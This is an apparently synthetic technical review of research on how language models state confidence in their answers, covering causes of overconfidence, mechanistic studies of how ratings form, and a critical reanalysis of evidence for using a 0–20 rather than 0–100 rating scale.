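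Penalising overconfidence doesn't necessarily undo the crowding, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs that the model produces. The reasoning models that Wang and colleagues trained produced only a few distinct confidence values per question, which helps explain why their ECE improved but their AUROC didn't. Supervised training on confidence ratings before reinforcement learning doubled the number of distinct values, and AUROC then improved as well. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports the same crowding on coding problems, where correct and incorrect answers received the same few confidence values even after training that targeted calibration.

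*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares base and post-trained versions of six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and finds that the base models were already poorly calibrated but the post-trained ones were worse. For each MMLU question, the researchers asked for a percentage confidence in each of the four options separately. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.39 for the base models, 0.55 for the post-trained models without the usual chat format, and 0.61 with it. The researchers call post-training the root cause of the overconfidence.

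But 0.39 is already poor. Since only one option in four is correct, a model that wrote random numbers from 0 to 100 would get about 0.31, and one that wrote 100 every time would get 0.75. The base models evidently weren't much good at giving percentages, and ECE doesn't show whether their numbers were too high or just scattered. A histogram of their ratings would help show which. If it had the same pile at 95 and 100, the reward explanation would be much less convincing.

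### Favouring the model's own answer

The same study tested whether models give higher ratings to answers that appear to be their own. The researchers put an answer in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's, then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. The six models' percentages averaged 18 points higher when the answer was in the model's turn. For GPT-5.2 the difference was 11 points. The difference also appeared on maths problems (10 points), questions about common misconceptions (8 points) and MMLU questions without answer options (about 17 points). Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have the opposite effect.

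The researchers suggest that a model treats an answer in its own turn as one it must have had reason to give. But the model hadn't chosen most of the answers in the main experiment, because the researchers placed all four options in the model's turn one after another, including the three wrong ones. The experiment therefore measures the effect of attribution, and the effect could be stronger or weaker for answers a model chose itself. The wording also differed slightly ("your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other).

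Attributing the answer to the user improved calibration, but the improvement looks like a uniform drop in the numbers:

| Model | Fall in average confidence (points) | Fall in ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 19.5 | 19.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | 35.4 | 34.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32.1 | 31.5 |

The two columns agree to within a point for every model. Because three quarters of the options are wrong, almost anything that lowers the ratings will lower ECE by a similar amount. The study's plots show no clear separation between correct and incorrect answers, so there is little sign that changing the speaker helps identify errors.

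Results from Llama 3.1 70B are evidence against the idea that the ceiling generally comes from models favoring their own answers. The model's ratings fell by only 1.5 points when the answer was presented as the user's, yet its percentages had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.41, so something else was keeping them high.

### Readiness to commit

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind proposes that a model's confidence rating may express how willing it is to commit to its answer, rather than how likely the answer is to be correct. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Across 46 combinations of model, benchmark, prompt and format, the ratings predicted this decision better than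 they predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. For token probabilities, the difference was close to zero.

A gap like this can arise even if the rating is an honest estimate of correctness. Suppose a model withdraws every answer that it rates below 80. Its ratings will predict withdrawal perfectly, but will predict correctness only as well as its estimates allow. To account for this, Kumaran removed the part of each rating that token probabilities could predict. For the four models that don't reason in writing first, the remainder of their ratings on a labelled scale still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

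This makes it unlikely that the ratings are just a noisier version of the token probabilities. It doesn't quite establish that they reflect the model's commitment to its answer, because a mistaken estimate of correctness would also raise the rating and make the model keep the answer, without making the answer right. The probability of a single option letter may well not reflect such an estimate.

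If the commitment account is right, ratings should be near the top for models that rarely withdraw an answer and lower for models that often do. A model that withdrew most of its answers while rating them all at 95 would be hard to explain. Gemma 4 31B already fits the account poorly. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it wrote 100 more than 98% of the time, and these numbers predicted its later decisions no better than chance, although its ratings on the labelled scale did predict them. So its readiness to commit varied from question to question, but its numeric ratings did not reflect even that.

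### Suggestibility

A model may also give a claim more credence simply because it appears in the prompt. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, call this suggestibility. In their example, a model with no information about someone called Kang Ji-hwan might assign 60% to the claim that Kang was born in 1980 and also 60% to the claim that Kang was born in 1990, although the two probabilities can't add up to more than 100%.

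If ignorance makes a model suggestible, its total confidence across rival answers should be higher on questions it gets wrong. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested this with Qwen3-8B on 1,000 trivia questions with ten candidate answers each, correcting for candidates that meant the same thing. The total had a higher mean and median on questions the model got wrong, with a long tail of very high values. Many questions it got right also had totals above 100%, perhaps because the model had guessed well.

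This test measured confidence as the probability of "Yes" when the prompt asked whether an answer was correct, so the result may not carry over exactly to confidence written as a number. The result also doesn't prove that an answer gets a higher rating because it appears in the prompt. A general bias toward "Yes" would also push totals above 100%, though it wouldn't by itself explain why the totals are higher on questions the model answered wrongly. Either way, the totals can be used to correct the ratings.

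The attribution experiment hints at how suggestibility combines with a model's preference for its own answers. When the user supplied the four MMLU options, the model's confidences in them added up to between 135% and 243%, depending on how the researchers asked. When the options appeared in the model's own turn, the totals were between 198% and 315%. The model seems to be overconfident in any answer it is shown, and more so when the answer appears in its own turn.

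### Missing information or lost reporting

Confidence scores may cluster near the top of the scale because the model has no better estimate. Or the model may have a better estimate that the number doesn't convey, in which case a different way of asking might elicit it.

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles for which the right level of certainty is known. For example, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. If the puzzle rules out red and white, the pencil must be in the blue box, but if it rules out only white, the pencil might be in the blue box. On 300 puzzles where the answer was uncertain, the model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it completed a sentence in words, 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5. So the model could usually distinguish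 certain from uncertain cases, but its numeric ratings hardly reflected the difference.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages the numeric format, because the prompt asked for a rating before the model had given any answer, and a 5 could conceivably express certainty that the puzzle has no definite solution. But a follow-up experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers identified 20 internal features, or patterns of activity, that make the model more likely to use words like "might", and strengthened them in cases where it had been wrongly certain. This corrected up to 32 of 34 errors in words and 30 of 82 errors in the format that allowed "I don't know", but only 1 of 241 errors in the numeric format. In those numeric cases, the model already gave "5" an average probability of 0.95, which was too high for strengthening the features to make much difference.

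Two other studies suggest that the information survives inside the model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted a direction of internal activity associated with confidence from base models and added it to their chatbot versions. This changed the chatbots' stated confidence in all three model families, so later training hadn't erased the direction. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model with a form of the Brier score, giving a reward of 2p − p² for a correct answer with stated confidence p and −p² for a wrong one. After training, when the model was wrong, it was mostly uncertain instead of confident. The researchers think that training changed only a late step that turns an existing signal into a number. Their results are consistent with that, but training on thousands of graded answers could also teach a model which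 kinds of question it tends to get wrong.

### How the model produces the number

Following the signal through the network can help show where it might get lost. A model processes text through a stack of layers, building an internal state at every token that it can use when processing later tokens. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model computes its confidence when the prompt requests it or has already done so by the end of the answer. Working mainly with Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions, they examined the line break just after the answer, where the model hasn't yet processed the request for a rating, and the colon just before the rating.

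They intervened in several ways:

- Adding a "high confidence" or "low confidence" direction to the state at the line break moved the rating up or down. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. At the colon, the same intervention worked best later, in layers 30 to 35.
- Copying the line-break state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, although the text of the question and answer stayed the same.
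- Preventing the colon from reading the question and answer directly changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control. Preventing it from reading the line break changed about 21%.

The model therefore seems to form an assessment right after answering, store it at the line break and retrieve it when it has to give a rating. Given the size of the effects, there are probably other routes too, as the researchers acknowledge. They found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and in the reasoning model Magistral Small.

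The stored assessment differs from the token probabilities, which explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the state at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues describe it as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Even so, stated confidence was slightly less accurate than the answer's average token probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. Gemma used both ends of the labelled scale in these experiments, so they show how a rating forms when ratings vary but don't explain why ratings so often fail to vary.

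Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, asked Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B factual questions and had them rate their answers from 0 to 99. They took wrong answers with high ratings, replaced each one in the model's turn with the correct answer, and kept the cases where this sharply reduced the model's preference for high numbers. They measured that preference just before the model wrote its rating, as the average score of six high numbers minus the average score of six low ones. Then they traced which parts of the network produced the difference.

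A small set of components in the middle and late layers produced most of the preference for high numbers. Removing 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of it. The components were largely the same on all three question sets. When the researchers weakened the signal from the top ten components, ECE on one set fell from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. On MMLU the improvement was smaller, from 0.281 to 0.188 for Qwen and from 0.171 to 0.074 for Llama.

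These gains come mostly from changing the average level of confidence. For Llama on the first question set, a moderate intervention gave an ECE of 0.063 and a Brier score of 0.146. A slightly stronger one reduced ECE to 0.020 but raised the Brier score to 0.161. The answers were the same in both cases, so the ratings almost certainly became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones as their average approached the model's accuracy.

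In a control experiment, Zhao and colleagues replaced Qwen's answers with substitutes. For a question about Henry Feilden's occupation, which Qwen had answered with "architect", they used "politician" (the correct answer), "political leader", "priest" and "board game". Across the test cases, all four kinds of substitute lowered the preference for high numbers by similar amounts, between 7.7 and 8.7 units. The researchers conclude that these components respond to the answer the model committed to, largely regardless of whether it is true. They had selected cases with a sharp drop, so some fall was likely with any substitute, but strikingly, a nonsensical answer lowered the preference about as much as the correct one. All the substitutes were in the model's turn, so this effect must be separate from the attribution effect.

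The two accounts may describe successive steps, even though one describes a sophisticated self-evaluation and the other a mechanism that hardly responds to whether an answer is true. In Gemma, the rating draws on the stored assessment about halfway through the network. In the smaller Qwen model, the components that raise the number are in the last third. The assessment could form first, and the late components could then turn it into a number that is too high. Nobody has yet shown both steps in the same model, and the models differ greatly in size.

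Kumaran's later study also narrows the disagreement about quality, by showing that a model's assessment of its answer can be elaborate and still have little to do with whether the answer is correct. The study trained simple classifiers on the state of Gemma 4 31B just after it answered. They predicted whether the model would later keep or withdraw the answer with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66.

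### What a new scale could change

A new scale is most likely to help when the problem arises as the model turns its assessment into a number. The habits attached to "95" and "100%" don't apply to letters or words, although a different numeric range may just produce different round numbers. For Qwen3-4B on puzzles and Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, a verbal format showed differences that the numeric one hid.

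Whether a new scale can avoid the effects of reward training depends on what the model learned. If training made particular numbers more likely, unfamiliar labels might avoid the problem. If it taught the model to sound confident in general, the model will choose the top label as often as it chose 100. Leng and colleagues attached only numbers to the responses, so their experiment can't show which of these happened.

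Changing the response scale seems less likely to help with the other causes. Models rated their own answers 18 points higher than the user's when they gave percentages and 27 points higher when they chose verbal labels, so labels made that bias worse. Changing who appears to have given the answer is a more direct remedy. The commitment study found no significant difference between numbers and labels in how far ratings favoured the decision over the truth. Suggestibility will affect any scale on which the model rates one claim at a time, and correcting it requires looking at rival answers too.

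No scale can elicit information that the model doesn't have. In Gemma 4, the classifier scored 0.66 for correctness, about the same as Kumaran got by combining the model's numeric ratings, verbal ratings and token probabilities. A better classifier might find more, but on those questions there was no sign that the model had much more information for a new scale to elicit.

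## Choosing the numeric range

Models leave most of a 0–100 scale unused, so a shorter scale might lose nothing and might even get them to spread their ratings more evenly. On a 0–20 scale, for example, each step is worth five points out of 100. According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), systematic study of how the method of collecting confidence affects results is "largely absent". The main exception is *Rescaling Confidence* (Dai, 2026), the source of the earlier finding that three values cover 78% to 92% of responses.

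### One question on thirteen scales

Dai gave six models 1,000 questions from MMLU, the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K (grade-school maths) and 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. After answering, each model rated its confidence as a whole number between two bounds. The lower bound always meant "no confidence at all" and the upper one "absolute certainty", so only the numbers changed. There were five ordinary ranges (0–5, 0–10, 0–20, 0–50 and 0–100), three with a raised lower bound (20–100, 40–100 and 60–100), and five odd ones such as 0–73 and 3–38. To compare them, Dai converts a rating c on a scale from l to u into

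(c − l) / (u − l)

which turns both 19 on the 0–20 scale and 95 on the 0–100 scale into 0.95.

The table gives the results for 0–100, averaged over the three datasets.

| Family | Model | Most common rating | Distinct values | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 95 (42.1%) | 21 | 81% | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68.4%) | 17 | 78% | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.74 |
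| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (35.6%) | 28 | 76% | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout | 90 (38.9%) | 24 | 72% | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B | 95 (51.2%) | 19 | 79% | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-30B | 100 (55.8%) | 15 | 68% | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.62 |

All six models were overconfident at the rating they gave most often. GPT-5.2 was right on about 85% of the answers it rated 95, Gemini on 79% of those it rated 100, and Qwen3-30B on 71%. The two Llama models have the same most common rating but the two Qwen models don't, so a model's family doesn't reliably predict which rating it will give most often.

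### What M-ratio measures

M-ratio comes from psychology experiments in which people choose between two responses and then rate their confidence. Suppose the task is to say whether a word was on a list studied earlier. The hit rate is the share of studied words that a person calls old, and the false-alarm rate is the share of new words that they also call old. Their ability to tell the two apart is

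d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Someone who recognises 84% of the old words and wrongly accepts 16% of the new ones has a d′ of about 2.

Meta-d′ starts from the confidence ratings. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce ratings that separate right answers from wrong ones as well as this person's do. The psychologists Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau, who introduced it in 2012, estimate it by fitting a statistical model to the full set of ratings. M-ratio is then

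M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

A ratio of 1 means that the ratings reflect all the information used to make the choice, and lower values mean that some of it was lost. Dividing should remove the advantage of an easy task. *The future of metacognition research* points out that AUROC keeps that advantage.

### The gain at 0–20

The next table gives the M-ratio for each of the ordinary ranges. It includes Llama 3 8B, which Dai added for this comparison only.

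| Model | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
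| Average | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Every model did best at 0–20 and worst at 0–5. The 0–20 range beat 0–100 by 0.03 to 0.08, a difference Dai reports as statistically significant for each model. Accuracy on the questions changed by less than one percentage point between ranges. GPT-5.2 and Maverick showed the same gains on MMLU when their output was more random. GPT-5.2 also showed them when the prompt gave it the role of a calibrated forecaster or swapped the meanings of the endpoints.

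The ratings also became much more varied. On MMLU, the entropy of GPT-5.2's ratings rose from 1.48 bits on the 0–100 scale to 2.85 bits on the 0–20 scale, equivalent to going from about three equally common values to about seven. Its M-ratio rose by only 0.03, so most of the added variety apparently had little to do with whether the answer was right.

Dai also looked at the probabilities that Maverick and Qwen3-235B assigned to possible ratings just before writing one. Multiples of five received 92.4% of the probability in Maverick and 94.1% in Qwen3-235B on the 0–100 scale, and 67.3% and 69.8% on the 0–20 scale. Dai attributes the preference to how often these numbers occur in training text. This may be right, but the probabilities aren't evidence of where the preference came from, and they largely repeat the ratings because the models always wrote the most probable token. A lower share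 on the 0–20 scale was also to be expected, because multiples of five there stand for 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and a model has to write 18 or 19 to report 90% or 95%.

### Raised lower bounds and odd ranges

If models placed their confidence by its position between the two endpoints, the choice of endpoints would hardly matter. It mattered a good deal. Raising the lower bound to 20 made little difference, but at 60–100 every model's M-ratio fell sharply:

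| Model | 0–100 | 20–100 | 40–100 | 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

Models didn't spread their ratings across the shorter range. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's ratings covered about 12 points on the 0–100 scale but only about 3 points on the 60–100 scale. A model may well use 95 on a 60–100 scale to mean an ordinary 95%, even if the prompt defines 60 as no confidence. The conversion formula would then wrongly turn that rating into 87.5%.

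For the odd ranges, each table cell shows GPT-5.2 and then Qwen3-30B, the models with the highest and lowest M-ratios on 0–100.

| Range | Multiples of five (%) | Out of range (%) | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 94.2 / 95.3 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.92 / 0.62 |
| 0–97 | 89.1 / 92.8 | 0.5 / 1.2 | 0.90 / 0.60 |
| 0–73 | 76.8 / 82.6 | 1.8 / 5.8 | 0.85 / 0.53 |
| 7–79 | 74.5 / 81.2 | 2.1 / 6.1 | 0.85 / 0.52 |
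| 14–86 | 72.1 / 80.1 | 2.4 / 6.5 | 0.84 / 0.52 |
| 3–38 | 58.3 / 68.4 | 8.6 / 21.2 | 0.72 / 0.40 |

Only about a fifth of the whole numbers in any of these ranges are multiples of five, so the preference for round numbers persists even on the 3–38 scale. On that scale, more than a fifth of Qwen3-30B's replies fell outside the range. The true figures may be higher, because Dai counts a reply as out of range only if it misses by more than 5% of the scale's width. Replies of 75 on the 0–73 scale and 100 on the 0–97 scale therefore don't count as out of range.

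The 0–97 scale is the most revealing of these. On the ordinary scale, Gemini gave 68.4% of its answers the top rating of 100. With 97 as the top, 93.8% of its ratings were multiples of five, and therefore 95 or lower, so at most 6.2% were 97. The ratings apparently moved to a nearby round number, even though the prompt said that 97 meant absolute certainty, so an odd upper bound seems to shift the crowding without removing it.

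### Is the gain real?

The tasks are the first of several reasons to doubt these M-ratios. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures using only two-choice tasks, because most of the measures apply only to those. MMLU questions have four options, and GSM8K questions have none. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) shows that the method can work for language models by fitting meta-d′ on tasks with exactly two possible responses.

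Dai also doesn't fit the model that Maniscalco and Lau proposed. The printed formula splits the ratings at a cut, counts everything above it as high confidence, and takes a simple difference:

z(share of correct answers rated high) − z(share of wrong answers rated high)

This resembles an older measure, Kunimoto's a′, which Rahnev left out of the comparison because it makes wrong assumptions about how confidence is distributed. The formula for d′ uses the same two shares. As printed, the two formulas would give every model an M-ratio of exactly 1, so the published ratios must come from a different calculation. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, describes a similar problem in his earlier work on open trivia questions, where both quantities came from the same table of correctness and confidence. This kept the ratio near 1, and he replaced it with a different measure.

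Dividing the published meta-d′ by the published M-ratio gives the d′ used to compute that ratio. On the 0–100 scale, this implied d′ is between 1.92 and 2.01 for all six models, although their accuracy ranges from 68% to 81%. A measure of task performance should vary more than that. The implied d′ also changes between scales when it shouldn't. Llama 4 Scout's M-ratio rose from 0.76 on 0–100 to 0.83 on 0–20, mostly because its implied d′ fell from 2.00 to 1.87, even though its accuracy did not fall. Its meta-d′ rose only from 1.52 to 1.55.

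Even the gains in meta-d′ are small, between 0.03 and 0.12. For comparison, Rahnev took one human dataset and lowered confidence by one point on some correct answers and raised it by one point on some wrong ones. Changing 2% of the ratings this way lowered meta-d′ by about 0.14. The scales and methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a few ratings could produce gains this small.

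### The cut changes with the scale

Dai uses cuts of 0.9 and 0.95 on the converted ratings. Both let through a different set of numbers on each scale:

| Range | Above 0.9 | Above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0–10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0–20 | 19, 20 | 20 |
| 0–50 | 46 to 50 | 48 to 50 |
| 0–100 | 91 to 100 | 96 to 100 |
| 60–100 | 97 to 100 | 99, 100 |
| 0–97 | 88 to 97 | 93 to 97 |

The hundred invented answers from the first section, 90 rated 95 and 10 rated 80, show how much this can matter. With the cut at 0.9 and the small-sample correction that Dai applies (adding 0.5 to each count), the formula gives 1.10 on the 0–100 scale, and also on the 0–20 scale if the model writes 19 and 16. On the 0–10 scale the model can't write 9.5. The result is still 1.10 if it writes 10, but falls to −0.52 if it writes 9, because then no answer counts as high. AUROC is 0.625 in every case, since the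 ratings still put the answers in the same order.

Real ratings take more than two values, so the effect on them would be smaller. Still, the cut puts 0–10 at a disadvantage unrelated to the model's knowledge. The comparison between 0–20 and 0–100 is fairer because the cut treats all multiples of five alike, so the cut alone probably doesn't explain the gain at 0–20.

The cut at 0.9 may explain part of the loss at 60–100. GPT-5.2's most common rating, 95, counts as high on the 0–100 scale but not on 60–100. However, the Llama models lost about as much, and their most common rating, 90, did not count as high even on 0–100. AUROC would have been the better measure for all these comparisons because it needs no cut, but Dai reports it only for the 0–100 baseline.

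How much the 0–20 scale improves calibration depends on how the evaluator groups the ratings. GPT-5.2's average ECE fell from 0.08 to 0.05. On MMLU, with ten groups of equal width, GPT-5.2's ECE fell from 0.082 to 0.054 and Maverick's from 0.115 to 0.082. With ten groups containing equal numbers of answers, GPT-5.2's fell only from 0.051 to 0.048 and Maverick's from 0.078 to 0.075.

### Figures that don't fit together

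Some of the published figures are inconsistent with each other. Gemini's AUROC is an example. No rating is higher than 100, so a wrong answer rated 100 can at best tie with a correct one. If a share c of the correct answers and a share e of the wrong ones are at the top of the scale, then

AUROC ≤ 1 − e × (1 − c/2)

Gemini rated 68.4% of its answers at 100 and got 79% of those right, with an overall accuracy of 78%. It therefore gave a rating of 100 to about 69% of its correct answers (c) and about 65% of its wrong ones (e). With those shares, its AUROC can't be higher than about 0.57, but the published figure is 0.79. For Qwen3-30B, the limit is about 0.64 and the published figure is 0.74.

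The overall accuracies don't match the results for the separate datasets either. Qwen3-30B scored 72% on MMLU, 62% on GSM8K and 58% on TruthfulQA, an average of 64%, but its overall figure is 68%. The other five models' overall figures are also too high, by roughly two or three points. Using the lower accuracies loosens the limits on AUROC to about 0.62 for Gemini and 0.69 for Qwen3-30B, which is still not enough.

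Other results are suspiciously uniform. GPT-5.2 has the same M-ratio on GSM8K as on TruthfulQA for each of the five ordinary ranges, although one tests maths and the other tests misconceptions. Each of the six main models gained the same amount from 0–20 on all three datasets, to within 0.01. The confidence intervals Dai gives for the pooled results suggest that chance alone should have produced more variation.

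Accuracy on GSM8K is surprisingly low, too, at 78% for GPT-5.2 and 75% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 2023, Xiong and colleagues reported 93.6% for GPT-4 on the same kind of problems when it reasoned step by step. Dai says the prompts did not use step-by-step reasoning, but the printed GSM8K prompt asks for a step-by-step solution. If the models did reason in writing, accuracy may be low because the scoring program marked correct answers as wrong. Some of the "confident errors" would then be correct answers with justified confidence, and every measure in the study would be inaccurate.

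The 0–20 scale may still be better than 0–100, but anyone relying on that result should first recompute it from the models' individual answers and ratings. The project page lists only the paper, its source files, figures and citation data, not those answers and ratings.

### Outside evidence on 0–20

*Metacognition in LLMs* repeats the finding and describes the improvement at 0–20 as marked and consistent, but adds no new test. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested it with GPT-4o mini on 14,267 factual questions from the PopQA dataset. The Brier score was 0.35 on 0–20 and 0.36 on 0–100, and ECE was 0.41 on both. Ratings on the 0–20 scale correlated slightly more strongly with the model's token probabilities (0.59 against 0.55). The researchers conclude that the format makes little difference.

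The comparison could easily have missed a small gain. GPT-4o mini answered only 38% of the questions correctly and was so overconfident that a constant rating of 38% would have earned a much better Brier score, about 0.24, than its own ratings did. With errors that large, a slight improvement in how the ratings rank the answers would hardly change the score. An AUROC for each scale would have shown whether the ranking improved for this model, but the comparison doesn't include one.

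In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) reports that AUROC is "format-stable" while M-ratio is not. "Format" there means the numerical precision of the model's weights, so the result isn't about response scales. Cacioli ran a compressed and an uncompressed version of Llama 3 8B on the same 3,000 trivia questions, using token probabilities to measure confidence. Arts questions had the lowest M-ratio of four subjects in one version (0.61) and the highest in the other (1.54). The subjects' AUROC order stayed the same, although individual values moved by up to 0.04.

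An unchanged order among only four subjects isn't strong evidence of stability. The M-ratios also have the problem Cacioli later identified, since trivia questions don't offer two choices. The comparison is a good reason to prefer AUROC when testing a new scale, but not a reason to choose any particular range.

### How many categories people need

Psychologists have studied the length of rating scales for about a century, and they often recommend far fewer than 21 categories. In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, Preston and Colman (2000) had 149 people, mostly students, rate a shop or restaurant on scales with 2 to 11 categories and on a 0–100 scale. Most repeated the ratings one to three weeks later.

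| Categories | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between first and second ratings | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Correlation with an overall rating | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Ratings on the 0–100 scale were significantly less stable than those on the eight- and nine-point scales. They agreed with people's overall ratings as well as those on any other scale did, though this may be partly because the overall ratings also used a 0–100 scale. People liked the ten-point scale best.

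Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity*, simulated answers to a 30-item questionnaire and found that the best number of response options was between four and seven. They tested up to nine options and found only slight improvements beyond seven. Both studies suggest that the benefit of extra categories levels off, but not that long scales do harm. Both also evaluate scales using scores summed over several items, where rounding errors on single items partly cancel out, which can't happen with a single confidence rating.

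Memory experiments are a closer comparison. In *The range of confidence scales does not affect the relationship between confidence* (Tekin and Roediger, 2017), 96 students studied lists of words, then decided which words in a test they had seen and rated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 4, 1 to 5, 1 to 20 or 1 to 100. Accuracy rose with confidence in the same way on all four scales, and a second experiment with faces gave the same result. The word experiment had only 24 students per scale, so it could have missed a difference as small as the one at 0–20.

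They also describe two earlier studies of people. In one, participants using a 99-point scale often answered in multiples of five, as the models did, which made it "effectively a 20-point scale". In the other, confidence tracked accuracy about equally well whether the scale started at 0 or at 50. People apparently cope with a raised lower bound better than the models did at 60–100, although the human and model studies measured this differently.

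### Picking a range

The 0–100 scale is still a sensible default. Most published results use it, and it lets a model distinguish 99 from 95, which matters when errors have serious consequences. The evidence for replacing it is too weak to justify changing a system that already works. If the ratings cluster on two or three values, though, another range is easy to try.

The best alternative to try is 0–20. It has an equivalent for every multiple of five on the 0–100 scale, so it loses little of what models normally express. Rounding existing 0–100 ratings to the nearest five would give the same 21 levels but can't add information. Any gain would have to come from the model giving different ratings on the new scale, and testing for that requires asking the same questions on both scales and comparing the AUROCs. A histogram will show whether ratings that clustered at 95 or 100 now cluster at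 19 or 20.

The 0–10 scale has no equivalent for 95, the most common rating from both GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-235B. A model that mainly uses 90, 95 and 100 has to give two of these the same rating, which could remove much of the useful variation. Dai's averages don't show whether this happens in practice. The 0–10 scale did about as well as 0–100 on M-ratio (0.77 against 0.76) but worse on meta-d′ (1.45 against 1.51), and the cut puts it at a disadvantage on both measures. The 0–10 scale is probably good enough for sorting answers into a few broad groups.

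There is little reason to use 60–100 or an irregular range. Even if the cut exaggerates the damage, the out-of-range replies are a nuisance, and the models kept choosing round numbers anyway. After any change of range, the operator also needs to reset the acceptance threshold using questions with known answers, because answers rated 18 out of 20 may not be correct as often as answers rated 90 out of 100.

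## Numbers, letters or words

With a new numeric range, the model still has to give a whole number, and models keep choosing round ones. The prompt can instead ask for a decimal from 0 to 1, a letter grade, a verbal label such as "fairly confident", or a named probability class. Cacioli's trivia study, in which accuracy collapsed, used ten such classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

Replacing the percentage with a decimal changes the scale least. A decimal with two places has the same 101 values as a percentage, and models still give mostly high ones. Wang and colleagues sampled ten replies per maths problem from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B, with confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. All three models used mostly a few high values, for wrong answers as well as right ones, and fewer than 5% of the ratings were below 0.5. *Evaluation pitfalls and sparsity limitations in LLM-based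 confidence estimates for classification* reports only eight distinct confidence values from Qwen3-32B.

A response scale can use letters or labels instead of numbers. If their order is clear, an evaluator can compute AUROC or withhold the lowest-rated answers without assigning numbers to the letters or labels. But ECE, the Brier score and the cost rule all require probabilities, so someone has to decide what probability a label such as "fairly confident" stands for.

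### Four formats in one benchmark

Yang and colleagues compared percentages, decimals, letters and words in a benchmark of 17 prompts. They used ten datasets, nine of them multiple-choice, and 11 models from the Gemma 1.1, Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and GPT families, all released in 2024. The letter prompt asked for a grade from A (very high confidence) to E (very low). The word prompt offered "very high", "high", "medium", "low" and "very low". For scoring, they converted both scales to 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.

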